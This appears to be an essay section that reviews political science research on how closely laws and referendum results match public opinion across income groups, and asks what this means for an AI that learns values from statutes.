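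Spending can respond to differences in what voters want and still be far from what they want. Suppose voters in three states want to spend $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000 per pupil on schools, and the states spend $15,000, $17,000 and $19,000. Spending rises by a dollar for every extra dollar voters want, so responsiveness is perfect, but every state overspends by $5,000. Now suppose voters in three other states have the same wishes, but all three states spend $12,000. Their responsiveness is zero, but one spends exactly what its voters want and the others miss by only $2,000. Matsusaka (2010) makes this point in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, against a large body of research that had used responsiveness to judge which governments serve their voters better.

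Something similar happens with policies that a state either has or doesn't have. Suppose support for a policy in ten states is 52, 55, 58, 61, 64, 67, 70, 73, 76 and 79 per cent, and vetoes mean that a state adopts the policy only when support reaches 70 per cent. Opinion determines which states have the policy, yet six of the ten lack it even though a majority wants it. Lax and Phillips also found that state policies tended to be more polarised than state opinion. Liberal states adopted liberal policies that their own residents opposed, and conservative states did the same with conservative policies. In such cases, policy follows a state's general outlook but goes further than its residents want on particular questions.

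A value learner could correct for a constant error if it knew its size. If states always adopted a policy once support reached 70 per cent, each statute would be strong evidence that at least 70 per cent of residents wanted it. Overshooting, in which liberal states pass laws more liberal than their residents want and conservative states pass laws more conservative, is harder to correct. The statutes of a very liberal or very conservative state are then better evidence of which party runs it than of what its residents think of each law.

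Matsusaka avoided slopes by looking only at questions with two possible answers, for which the majority's choice is clear. The ten questions included the death penalty, same-sex marriage, the estate tax and term limits for legislators. Across the 500 combinations of issue and state, policy matched the majority 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The result hardly changed when Matsusaka counted only people who voted (58 per cent) or who felt strongly (60 per cent), so neither low turnout nor intense minorities can account for the mismatches.

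The opinion data were rough, because they came from a national election survey that wasn't designed to represent individual states, and for about a third of the cases Matsusaka had to infer opinion from a state's general ideology. But congruence depends only on which side has the majority, and for seven of the ten issues the same side had it in all fifty states, so an error of several points would rarely change whether a law counted as congruent. Leaving out the inferred cases lowered congruence only to 57 per cent.

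State policy matched majority opinion more often when the majority was larger. It matched 45 per cent of the time when the majority was 60 per cent or smaller, which is no better than chance, and 78 per cent of the time when the majority was above 90 per cent. The match also varied by issue. Policy agreed with majority opinion on same-sex marriage in 88 per cent of states, but on term limits in only 32 per cent. Most voters wanted term limits for legislators, but legislators were slow to restrict their own time in office.

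Matsusaka also found that policy was more liberal than the majority wanted in 33 per cent of all cases and more conservative in 8 per cent. But the majority took the conservative side in 86 per cent of cases, so policy had few chances to be too conservative. States went against a conservative majority about 38 per cent of the time and a liberal majority about 57 per cent of the time. Nearly all the cases where they went against a liberal majority concerned job discrimination against gay people and public funding of abortion, so ten issues are far too few to show a general lean in either direction. An AI developer who wanted to correct for political bias in state statutes could conclude from the same data that they lean liberal or that they lean conservative, depending on which percentages the developer used.

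Legislatures did not make all of these policies. Congruence was 64 per cent in states where citizens can put their own proposals to a vote and 54 per cent in states where they can't. It was also higher where judges have to face voters to keep their jobs (61 to 65 per cent) than where governors, legislatures or commissions both appoint and reappoint them (45 per cent). The 59 per cent figure therefore measures state government as a whole, and statutes written by legislatures may match majority opinion somewhat less often.

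### Counts from Europe

The largest count outside the United States comes from Persson and Sundell's *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2023). They searched international surveys from 1978 to 2017 for questions about specific policies, such as joining NATO, closing nuclear power plants or raising spending on pensions, and found about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries. Research assistants then checked whether the country's government had made each proposed change within five years.

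Persson and Sundell divided respondents by income and measured congruence, the percentage of a group whose preference matched the outcome. When 70 per cent of a group favours a change, the case scores 70 if the government makes it and 30 if the government does nothing. A government that always sided with the majority would therefore score only 60 on a question that divided people 60 to 40. Average congruence was 55 per cent for the middle 60 per cent of earners, the group closest to the public as a whole. This is almost identical to the figure for the US Congress, but the American studies count how often the outcome matches the majority. When Persson and Sundell did the same for middle earners, the figure was 51 per cent. They trust this measure less because a small change in the wording of a question can turn a narrow majority into a minority.

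Other European research points to a stronger link. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, in *The opinion-policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, compared opinion on specific issues with the policies in place in 31 democracies and found a strong positive relationship and substantial congruence. But the link was weaker when Toshkov, Mäder and Rasmussen (2020), in *Party government and policy responsiveness*, studied policy changes on 306 issues in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom. Public support made change more likely and faster, but the effect was relatively weak.

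The difference between laws in place and changes to the law probably explains some of the disagreement. Laws in place include arrangements that most people accepted long ago and no government would try to change, while proposals concentrate on whatever is still in dispute. A legislative corpus contains both old and new statutes, so a congruence rate based only on recent proposals may understate how accurately the corpus records public preferences. The comparison with Europe also suggests that the US Senate doesn't fully explain the American figures. Parliamentary systems mostly have fewer vetoes, yet their governments didn't follow majorities on proposed changes much more closely.

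### Which issues researchers count

All of these percentages depend on which issues are counted. Pollsters ask about issues that are in the news and that people disagree about, and most legislation doesn't involve such issues. The sociologist Paul Burstein drew a random sample of 60 bills introduced in Congress in 1989 and 1990 and looked for polls on them. He found polling on the subject of only about one bill in five, and even then it was not always clear that the poll question matched the bill.

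Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, tested how much the choice of issues affects the results. Researchers usually start with poll questions and then look up what the government did. Barabas started with hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and then looked for polls about them. Public opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes, and on the issues with the most media attention, more popular policies were less likely to succeed. Barabas then reviewed published studies and confirmed that the results depend on whether researchers begin with the polls or with the agenda.

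The result for prominent issues is surprising, because legislators who fear voters should follow opinion most closely when voters are watching. Lax and Phillips did find higher congruence on prominent issues in the states. One possible explanation is that a popular proposal's failure partly causes its prominence. A popular proposal that passes quickly will drop out of the news, while one that the Senate blocks for ten years stays in it, as gun control has. Prominent issues would then include an unusual number of popular proposals that failed, even if publicity itself made legislators more responsive.

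Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki think that congruence would be higher than 55 per cent if polls covered everything Congress deals with. Many ideas are so unpopular that nobody proposes them, and each of those is a match between law and opinion. Congress also does a lot of routine business that hardly anyone objects to, such as authorising budgets and approving grants. Pollsters no longer ask about many settled disputes, such as whether to bring back Prohibition or abolish nutrition labels, because existing law is what people want. Matsusaka makes the same point about the states, which all fund police forces and hold jury trials without much argument.

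This is probably right about congruence, but it is less reassuring for a value learner. Ideas that nobody proposes produce no statutes, so they raise the congruence rate without making the legislative corpus more accurate. Routine and settled laws do help, because they are in the corpus and the public supports them, but they mostly teach a value learner things it could have learned elsewhere, such as that people want safe food and a fire brigade. A value learner would need statutes most on questions where public preferences are hard to guess. Those questions are closer to the contested issues in the surveys, where a law's passage is only weak evidence of public support.

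The figures also leave out provisions that would be controversial if people knew about them, but that get no media coverage and therefore no polls. Including these provisions could lower the figures. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki acknowledge that narrow interests may do best on these issues, and that nobody knows how many there are. The provisions still enter the corpus when they pass.

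## Referendums on laws that legislatures had passed

In a referendum on an enacted law, voters decide on the same text that the legislature passed, and if most of them reject it, it stops being law. A poll about a bill, by contrast, usually asks about the general idea, and the people who answer it have nothing at stake. Citizens of 23 American states can force a referendum on a law, called a veto referendum, by collecting enough signatures. In California they have 90 days after the governor signs a law to collect signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor.

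Voters also hear campaign arguments before they decide, and opinion can change a good deal in that time. Matsusaka, in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2025), cites research showing that early polls on ballot measures do not reliably predict the final vote. The data firm Catalist is more positive in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021), which describes a comparison of polls with ballot results. The comparison found a strong correlation and no overall lean to the left or right, though the errors seemed to depend on how the poll worded the question and how the measure would change existing law. Both findings can be true, because measures with more support in polls can tend to get more votes even if some that poll at 55 per cent lose.

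### Thirty-three challenged laws

Matsusaka looked for every state veto referendum from 2000 to 2022 and found results by legislative district for 33 laws in ten states. The laws dealt with subjects as different as same-sex marriage, charter schools and the "Fighting Sioux" name of North Dakota's state university teams. Matsusaka made 4,192 comparisons between a legislator's vote on a law and the majority vote in that legislator's district. Legislators voted with the district majority 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

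Voters upheld 18 of the laws and repealed 15. Legislators' votes matched their districts 80 per cent of the time on the upheld laws and 49 per cent on the repealed ones. Matsusaka considers the upheld laws closer to normal legislation, and so treats the overall rate of 66 per cent as a lower bound for laws in general. But part of the difference arises because every law in the sample had passed, so most of the votes were in favour. Votes in favour will match most districts if the law is popular and few if it isn't. The 80 per cent rate therefore applies to laws already known to be popular, and a value learner doesn't know whether a given statute is popular.

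Legislators can also follow their districts and still pass a law that the state rejects. The highest match between legislators' votes and their districts' votes, 92 per cent, was on California's 2003 health insurance law, which voters repealed. Suppose a law has 55 per cent support in each of two districts and 30 per cent in a third of the same size. If all three legislators vote with their districts, the law passes by two votes to one but loses the referendum with 47 per cent of the vote.

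### Wolves in Alaska

According to Ballotpedia's *Alaska ballot measure 3 (1996)*, Alaskans voted by 58 to 42 per cent in 1996 to ban hunting wolves and several other animals on the same day the hunter had been in the air. Hunters could no longer spot a wolf from a plane, land and shoot it. Less than four years later the legislature passed *An Act Relating to management of game* (2000) over the governor's veto. The act allowed the practice again in areas where the state was controlling wolves to protect the game they prey on. The Senate approved it by 14 votes to 5 and the House by 27 to 11.

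Opponents forced a referendum, and voters rejected the law statewide and in 29 of the 40 House districts. Since only 11 districts supported it, at least 16 of the 27 House members who voted for it went against the majority in their own districts. These members had the 1996 results to consult, though legislators do sometimes misjudge what their constituents want. The supporters' ballot statement, which the Animal Legal & Historical Center reproduces in *Alaska. Ballot Measure 6*, denied that the law gutted the 1996 initiative and mentioned a recent wolf attack on a six-year-old boy.

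Even this vote is an imperfect record of opinion. A "yes" vote rejected the law, according to Ballotpedia's page on the 2000 referendum, so some people may have voted the wrong way by mistake.

The legislature reversed the voters again in 2003, according to ICT's *How partisan politics can make ballot measures undemocratic*. In August 2008, 55 per cent of voters rejected an initiative on airborne hunting that would have extended the restrictions to grizzly bears. About 191,000 people voted on it, compared with 235,000 in 1996. Because fewer people voted and the question was different, the result doesn't show that Alaskans had changed their minds about wolves. A value learner reading Alaska's statutes would have concluded in 2001 that the public opposed land-and-shoot wolf hunting and in 2004 that it approved, whether or not the public had changed its mind.

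### Ideology and the fear of losing office

Matsusaka classed each legislator as progressive or conservative from past voting records, and used the referendum results to work out which side each district took on each law. Legislators voted with their district's majority 93 per cent of the time when it agreed with their ideology, but only 28 per cent of the time when it didn't. That fell to 6 per cent for strongly ideological legislators in districts where more than 70 per cent of voters took the other side, so legislators misjudging closely divided districts can't be the main explanation for votes against the majority.

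The method is somewhat circular. Matsusaka classified laws as conservative mainly by whether Republican legislators had voted for them, so it is unsurprising that conservatives appear to vote for conservative laws. But the split was nearly the same, 90 per cent against 26 per cent, when Matsusaka classified the laws by which districts had supported them in the referendum. It also persisted when Matsusaka compared the same legislator's votes on different laws. The scores can't fully separate a legislator's convictions from party loyalty, but in either case the constituents' view of the particular law matters less.

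About 88 per cent of the legislators shared their district's overall leaning, and the share was much the same whether or not they voted with the district on the law in question. The mismatches arose when voters departed from their usual side on one issue and their legislator didn't, as when a Republican district favours a minimum wage. Similarly, Robinson (2021) found that successful ballot initiatives tend not to line up fully with the division between the parties. Citizens seem to use initiatives partly for measures that neither party's legislators will take up.

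Legislators in close races did not follow their districts more closely than those in safer seats, which suggests that they were not voting mainly to keep their seats. The chance that a legislator's vote matched the district's differed by less than one percentage point between a winning margin of zero and one of 40 points. Legislators whom term limits barred from running again were one to three points less likely to vote with their districts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Votes on laws that received front-page coverage were 17 points more likely to match, but the difference shrank to about five points and was no longer statistically significant when Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislator.

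The results suggest that laws follow opinion more because voters elect like-minded legislators (selection) than because legislators fear being voted out (accountability). Matsusaka found that legislators' votes matched district opinion better in safe seats than in competitive ones, because a one-sided district nearly always elects someone who shares its outlook. Swiss evidence also supports selection. In *Full Transparency of Politicians' Actions Does Not Increase the Quality of Political Representation*, Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2014) found that publishing how individual politicians voted did not bring their votes closer to the public's.

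Legislators can still respond to a strong enough signal from voters. In 2011 Ohio's voters rejected a law restricting collective bargaining by public employees, and Kogan found in *When Voters Pull the Trigger* that Republican legislators voted more moderately afterwards. Every legislator in Matsusaka's sample worked in a state with elections and referendums, so the comparisons can't show how they would have voted without either.

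### Switzerland and California

Swiss citizens can challenge a federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days, and constitutional amendments always go to a popular vote. *The (Ir-)Relevance of Demographic Characteristics for Substantive Representation* (Kläy, Portmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 54,792 votes in parliament with surveys taken after 270 referendums, some of them on proposals from citizens. Members of parliament agreed with the majority of higher-income voters 67.4 per cent of the time and with the majority of lower-income voters 64.9 per cent of the time. The gap was not statistically significant after adjusting for turnout and other factors. Members agreed with the majority of women less often than with the majority of men, by about three points, even after the adjustments.

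Members who shared a voter group's sex, age, education or type of home district were about as likely as other members to vote with that group's majority. Shared politics mattered much more. Left-wing members voted with the majority of left-wing voters 89 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for other members.

Earlier Swiss studies tried to isolate how much constituents' opinions influence their representative. Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2013), in *Quantifying parliamentary representation of constituents' preferences with quasi-experimental data*, found that legislators were only slightly more likely to accept a proposal if their constituents did. A 2011 working paper of the same title, using somewhat fewer proposals, estimated the increase at 16.8 percentage points. Eichenberger, Stadelmann and Portmann (2011), in *Evaluating the Median Voter Model's Explanatory Power*,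 found an increase of 8.4 points for senators voting on 24 proposals. Yet the median voter's position predicted the senators' votes 17.6 points better than chance, which implies that the two matched about two thirds of the time. Representatives can agree with their constituents fairly often without being much influenced by them. In a separate paper on the 33 American laws, Matsusaka (2025) found that responsiveness did not reliably predict congruence.

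In *Does Less Income Mean Less Representation?*, Brunner, Ross and Washington (2011) compared how legislators and the public voted on 77 California proposals from 1991 to 2008. They divided each district's neighbourhoods into thirds by average income. Legislators voted with the majority in the poorest third 77 per cent of the time and with the majority in the richest third 75 per cent. The figures are close mostly because majorities in rich and poor neighbourhoods usually voted the same way.

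Whether legislators voted more often with rich or poor neighbourhoods depended on their party. Democrats voted with the poorest third of neighbourhoods 79 per cent of the time and with the richest third 74 per cent. Republicans voted with the richest third 77 per cent of the time and with the poorest third 74 per cent. When the researchers held constant the views of the neighbourhoods with the most supporters of the legislator's own party, about two thirds of the difference in influence between rich and poor disappeared. They concluded that people lose out because their representative belongs to the other party, not because they are poor.

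This is good evidence about how legislators vote on the floor, but it doesn't cover bills that never get there. Neighbourhood averages are also an imprecise way to identify the rich. Even the top tenth of neighbourhoods contains many ordinary earners, and a few very wealthy donors would be indistinguishable from them in the averages.

### Laws that nobody challenges

Citizens challenge only a small share of the laws that legislatures pass, and Matsusaka expects the unchallenged ones to match public opinion better. The California figures are consistent with this. Most of those 77 proposals had to go to voters whether or not anyone objected, and legislators matched their districts 76 per cent of the time. But most also needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would have weeded out many divisive proposals.

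A law can also escape challenge because nobody affected by it has enough at stake to organise. The sugar quota, which costs each household $10 a year, is a likely example. So the 15 repeals in 33 challenges don't give a failure rate for statutes in general, and the true rate may not even be lower.

Referendum results also leave out the preferences of people who don't vote. Brunner and colleagues found that turnout on California ballot proposals rose with neighbourhood income. This may not matter when judging whether legislators serve the people who elect them, but an AI meant to learn a society's values should presumably count the values of non-voters too.

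Campaigns are also expensive, and money could affect both which laws opponents challenge and how the vote goes. This doesn't mean business simply buys the results. In other work on California, Matsusaka found that business groups opposed citizens' initiatives more often than they supported them, and fared better with measures the legislature had proposed.

### Reading a statute through the votes behind it

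If legislators vote mostly by ideology, a statute mainly records their outlook. That is still some evidence of what voters want, because most districts elect a legislator who broadly agrees with them. This evidence is weakest where voters hold a mixture of views that neither party offers. A value learner trained on statutes would tend to infer that people who want strict immigration laws also want low minimum wages, because legislators who pass strict immigration laws usually oppose raising the minimum wage.

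The votes behind a statute can be more informative than its text. Matsusaka estimated how likely legislators were to vote for a law, depending on their ideology and on how much of the district supported it:

| Support in the district | Legislator ideologically opposed | Legislator ideologically in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 78% |
| 60% | 50% | 94% |

A legislator who likes the law will probably vote for it in either district, with a probability of 94 per cent where 60 per cent of people support the law and 78 per cent where 40 per cent do. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a vote for the law would raise a value learner's estimate that the district supports it from 50 per cent to only 55 per cent. For a legislator who dislikes the law, the ratio is about 2.5, and the estimate rises to 71 per cent. A vote against the law by a legislator expected to like it is even stronger evidence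 of the district's view, because it is about four times as likely in the district with 40 per cent support as in the one with 60 per cent.

A developer could therefore give more weight to statutes that passed with votes from ideological opponents than to those that passed on party lines. Roll-call records are public, so this would be cheaper than commissioning a survey on every law. But the estimates come from only 33 contested state laws, and agreement between the parties does not guarantee public support, as the 2008 rescue of Wall Street showed.

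## Whether policy follows the affluent more than other citizens

Californian legislators voted with poor neighbourhoods about as often as with rich ones, and the gap between income groups in Switzerland was small. Yet the best-known research on inequality in American politics concluded that policy follows the affluent and ignores nearly everyone else. If that is right, a value learner trained on statutes would learn the preferences of the affluent and attribute them to the whole public.

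### Gilens's data

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether people favoured or opposed 1,779 specific changes in US policy. For each proposed change, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income (the poor, the middle and the affluent). Few respondents had incomes exactly at those percentiles, so he fitted a curve relating support to income and read the three values from it. He then checked whether the government made the change within four years, which it did for about a third of the proposals.

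Adoption became more likely as support rose in any of the three groups. But this is little evidence of which groups had influence, because they agree so often that a government that listened only to the affluent would still seem to respond to everyone. Support among the affluent has a correlation of 0.94 with support among the middle and 0.84 with support among the poor.

In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens therefore concentrated on proposals where two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. The poor and the affluent differed by that much on 723 proposals. For these, Gilens estimated policy's responsiveness at 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor, where zero would mean that adoption doesn't depend on a group's support. These estimates, which Enns reproduced exactly, imply that when support among the affluent rises from 30 to 70 per cent, the chance of adoption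 rises from about 24 to 41 per cent. The same rise among the poor moves it from 34 to 35 per cent. Middle-income citizens did no better than the poor on the 322 proposals where their support differed from that of the affluent by more than 10 points.

Gilens and Benjamin Page took a different approach in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They put everyone's preferences into one equation, to measure each group's independent influence:

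Policy change = α + β₁ × middle + β₂ × affluent + β₃ × interest groups + error

Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when analyzed separately, with estimates of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59. When all three were in the same equation, the estimates for affluent citizens and interest groups fell only slightly, to 0.76 and 0.56, while the estimate for middle-income citizens fell to 0.03. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

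### Winning without influence

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that people can get the policies they want without having any influence, even on proposals where their level of support differs from that of the affluent. Policy on those proposals ended up about where it would have if policymakers had followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent. For example, if middle-income people support three proposals at 30, 50 and 70 per cent and the affluent support them at 45, 65 and 85 per cent, each proposal has a 15-point gap, but both groups rank the three in the same order. A government that adopts the most popular proposals will therefore choose the same ones whichever group it follows.

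Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that he and Page had already made this point. They had written that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because their preferences tend to resemble those of the elite. He objected that citizens who get what they want by coincidence are not governing themselves.

That objection matters more for democracy than for value learning, which only needs policy to match citizens' preferences. A value learner would still go wrong if it generalized that match to subjects on which the affluent and other citizens disagree, or if the two groups' views later diverged.

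### Separating groups that mostly agree

Bashir (2015) questioned whether any equation could separate the influence of middle-income and affluent citizens, since their preferences are so similar. Bashir created artificial data with the same correlations as Gilens and Page's, but gave middle-income citizens a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. Applied to these data, Gilens and Page's method estimated middle-income influence at essentially zero in more than 20 per cent of trials.

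Gilens replied in 2016 that correlated preferences make the estimates less precise but do not bias them, and that they were still precise enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. Gilens also found two faults in Bashir's simulation. It set the middle's influence before converting the outcomes to yes or no, and the conversion shrank that influence from 0.41 to 0.30. It then kept only the artificial datasets that closely resembled the real one, about 5 per cent of the total, and in those the middle's estimated influence averaged 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, the estimate was near zero in fewer than 1 per cent of trials.

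Gilens has the stronger argument. If data like the actual data would rarely arise when middle-income citizens have real influence, then the actual data are evidence against that influence, and Bashir's selection concealed this evidence.

Some of Bashir's simpler observations don't depend on the simulation. When at least 80 per cent of the middle favoured a change, it happened 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when at least 80 per cent of the affluent did. When neither group favoured a change, it still happened 23 per cent of the time, about half as often as when the middle overwhelmingly supported it. Gilens and Page's equation also accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so whether a proposal passes depends mostly on things other than the influence of the affluent.

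A more serious weakness of Gilens and Page's method is how it handles survey errors. The wording of a question can push every group's answers in the same direction, and this shared error biases the results. Without a correction, the equation gives −0.93 for the middle and 1.66 for the affluent. That would mean the government tends to do the opposite of what the middle wants, which Gilens and Page rejected as implausible. To estimate the shared error, Gilens found 161 sets of questions about the same proposal, asked in the same year but worded differently. From the differences between versions, he calculated that this error produced 17 per cent of the covariance (the tendency to move together) between the middle's preferences and the affluent's, and removed that amount.

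Enns argues that 17 per cent is too high, because Gilens counted every difference between versions as error. One pair of questions asked about laws against violating people's privacy. Support was 13 to 16 points lower in each income group when the question mentioned that the law could put companies out of business than when it mentioned making violations a crime. Those are different laws, and people may really like one less than the other. Enns then tried other corrections for survey error:

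| Correction | Middle | Affluent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.93 | 1.66 |
| Shared error (Gilens and Page) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Random error in each group's answers | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 |

Enns doesn't claim that any of these is correct, and random error is a different problem from shared error. But if a method can show either group as dominant depending on a correction nobody can check, it is poor evidence that the middle has no influence. The estimate for interest groups barely changed under any of the three corrections.

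### When majorities take opposite sides

If 60 per cent of middle-income citizens and 75 per cent of affluent citizens support a proposal, there is a preference gap, but most people in both groups want it to pass. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined Gilens's proposals and counted only those that a majority of one group favoured and a majority of the other opposed. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in their research review *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, report that the two groups disagreed in this sense on only about one proposal in ten. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle on 47 per cent.

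This test is the most intuitive, and its result is hard to reconcile with a government that ignores the middle. But one in ten is only about 180 proposals, so the affluent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 60 per cent.

The near-even split may also hide an advantage for the affluent. Most proposals fail, whoever supports them, and Bashir notes that when the two groups disagree, the middle is more often the one that wants to keep things as they are. An invented set of 100 disagreements shows what this could do to a legislative corpus:

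| | Proposals | Adopted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent in favour, middle against | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Middle in favour, affluent against | 40 | 11 | 29 |

The affluent win 53 times, with 24 proposals adopted and 29 rejected, and the middle wins 47 times. But 24 of the 35 resulting statutes, or 69 per cent, are ones that the affluent wanted and the middle didn't. Most of the middle's wins came when a proposal it opposed failed, so they never enter the corpus.

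### How preference gaps can mislead

In 2026, Enns argued that Gilens's other method, the restriction to preference gaps, had produced the finding that the poor have no influence. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Here is an invented example with 400 proposals, all with a gap of 20 points:

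| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 100 | 30 |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 100 | 50 |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 100 | 10 |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 100 | 30 |

Among the proposals that the affluent like more, adoption rises from 30 to 50 per cent as support in both groups rises by 20 points. Among those that the poor like more, it rises from 10 to 30 per cent. In each half of the table, then, more popular proposals are adopted more often, and the result is the same whether popularity is measured among the poor or the affluent.

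If we combine the halves and sort the proposals by support among the poor, 30 per cent pass whether support is 30, 50 or 70 per cent. At 50 per cent support, for example, 60 of the 200 proposals pass. The poor therefore seem to have no influence. When we sort the same proposals by support among the affluent, the pass rate goes from 10 to 30 to 50 per cent as support rises, so the affluent seem to have a great deal of influence.

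This happens because proposals that the affluent like more start with a better chance of adoption, and they are also the ones with low support among the poor. That advantage cancels out the effect of the poor's support and exaggerates that of the affluent's. Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data. Restricting the data to large gaps in support makes the distortion worse, because a proposal that the poor like at least 10 points less than the affluent can't have very high support among the poor, and one that they like at least 10 points more can't have very low support among them.

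To test whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages and correlations as the real one. In these, the preferences of the poor and the affluent had the same effect on policy (0.164), and proposals that the affluent liked more had the same baseline advantage in being adopted as in the real data. When Enns analysed these datasets by Gilens's method, the typical estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46.

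Enns also corrected the real data in two ways, by adding a term for the head start to the equation and by discarding proposals until those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more had the same spread of support.

| | Gilens's method | Term for the head start | Same spread of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Affluent | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The difference between the groups disappears. The result for the middle group is less clear. Its estimate rises from −0.01 to 0.66 when the spread of support is the same, but only to 0.25 when the term for the head start is included, and the 0.25 could be due to chance.

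Gilens's method leads to other conclusions that are hard to believe. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that women's preferences had no effect on policy, or even a negative one, although women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. Enns applied it to party supporters and found no clear sign that policy responded to Democrats or independents from 1981 to 2002. Most of these results also changed substantially after the corrections.

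Enns also shows that we can't conclude that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When Enns simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, the corrected method still gave the poor an estimate of 0.31, and it gave the affluent the same estimate when the simulated government listened only to the poor.

The invented table has the same ambiguity. Its adoption rates fit perfectly if legislators ignore the poor and each proposal's chance of passing is its support among the affluent minus 20 points. They fit equally well if the chance is the average of the two groups' support minus 30 points, with a head start of 20 points for proposals that the affluent like more. They even fit if legislators ignore the affluent and the chance is the poor's support minus 40 points, with a head start of 40 points for the same proposals. More data of this kind couldn't show which explanation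 is true. Real gaps between the two groups' support vary more than those in the table, but according to Enns, not enough to settle the question.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by using the gap itself to predict policy. Enns shows with a line of algebra why this fails:

Policy change = α + β × (affluent − poor) = α + β × affluent − β × poor

This equation gives the two groups equal and opposite estimates whatever the data. In Gilens's data, they are 2.70 for the affluent and −2.70 for the poor. A positive estimate for the gap therefore can't show that policy responds more to the affluent, because the equation requires the two groups' estimated effects to be opposite.

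Gilens commented on the article before it appeared, as Enns acknowledges, but neither Gilens nor Page seems to have published a reply.

### The head start

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) accepted the point about Simpson's paradox but asked Enns whether it changed the political conclusion much. Proposals that the affluent like more than other people do are still more likely to become law. That seemed to Gelman close to what most people had taken from Gilens.

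Enns answered first that a head start is different from responsiveness. If policy doesn't respond to most citizens, they can do nothing about it, but if it does, more political participation could achieve more. Enns also found it absurd to imagine politicians calculating the difference between two groups' support and acting on it, so something else must produce the head start.

The second answer was that the head start may not benefit the affluent. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported cutting Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, by $700 million. Because support was higher among the affluent, the estimates imply that the cut had a better chance of adoption than an equally unpopular proposal with more support among the poor. But most of the affluent opposed the cut, so adopting it would not have given them what they wanted.

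This second answer works for unpopular proposals but not for popular ones. Two of Enns's own examples are ending a tax penalty on married couples and helping students who can't afford college. 81 per cent of the affluent supported each, but the poor were much keener on college aid (94 per cent) than on the tax change (52 per cent). Yet the tax change had the higher estimated chance of adoption. Enns grants that this may be an advantage for the affluent, but points out that they wanted college aid just as much and were less likely to get it.

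The size of the head start matters more to a value learner than whom it benefits. Enns's estimates imply that a proposal supported by half the affluent has about a 38 per cent chance of adoption if support among the poor is at least 10 points lower, and a 24 per cent chance if it is at least 10 points higher, so the proposal with less overall support is more likely to pass. Even a government that listened only to the affluent shouldn't produce this difference, since the affluent support both proposals equally. Survey errors could account for some of it. Otherwise, something besides the preferences of the affluent must favour the proposals that the poor like less.

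The political scientist Robert Erikson suggested in 2015 that proposals favoured by people on lower incomes face more political obstacles. Organised interests, the very rich or politicians with their own convictions might oppose them, and the proposals may also tend to cost public money. Gelman suggests another possibility, based on earlier work on red and blue states. Political differences between states follow the views of richer voters much more closely than those of poorer voters, so richer voters' views could predict what politicians do even if politicians weren't responding to them.

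Whichever explanation is right, statutes contain too many policies that appeal more to the affluent than to other citizens, and too few that appeal more to the poor. An AI that learned its values from those statutes would learn the same bias.

### The public compared with organised interests

Since Gilens's data can't separate the income groups, Enns treated the public as a whole and compared it with organised interests. Gilens had recorded the positions of 43 prominent groups on each proposal. Some were business groups, such as the Chamber of Commerce and the American Bankers Association, and others were mass-based groups with large memberships, such as trade unions, the National Rifle Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. Their positions barely correlate with public opinion (−0.07 for business groups and 0.13 for mass-based ones), so Enns could estimate their influence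 separately from the public's.

Going from the least popular proposal in the data to the most popular multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22 (a coefficient of 3.11), if the positions of business and mass-based groups stay the same. Going from the strongest opposition in the data to the strongest support multiplies the odds by about 11 for business groups (2.37) and about 3 for mass-based groups (1.11). The difference between the public and business could be due to chance, and it depends partly on how extreme the most extreme proposals happened to be.

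This result is more encouraging for value learning than anything in Gilens and Page. Among proposals on which business groups took the same position, the more popular ones were adopted more often, so adoption carries some information about what the public wants. But business support made almost as much difference as public support, and business groups' positions were unrelated to public opinion. A value learner given only the statute can't determine which kind of support got it passed. Public opinion here also has a correlation of 0.99 with the opinion of middle-income citizens, so the result doesn't show that the poor have independent influence.

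### Other studies and other countries

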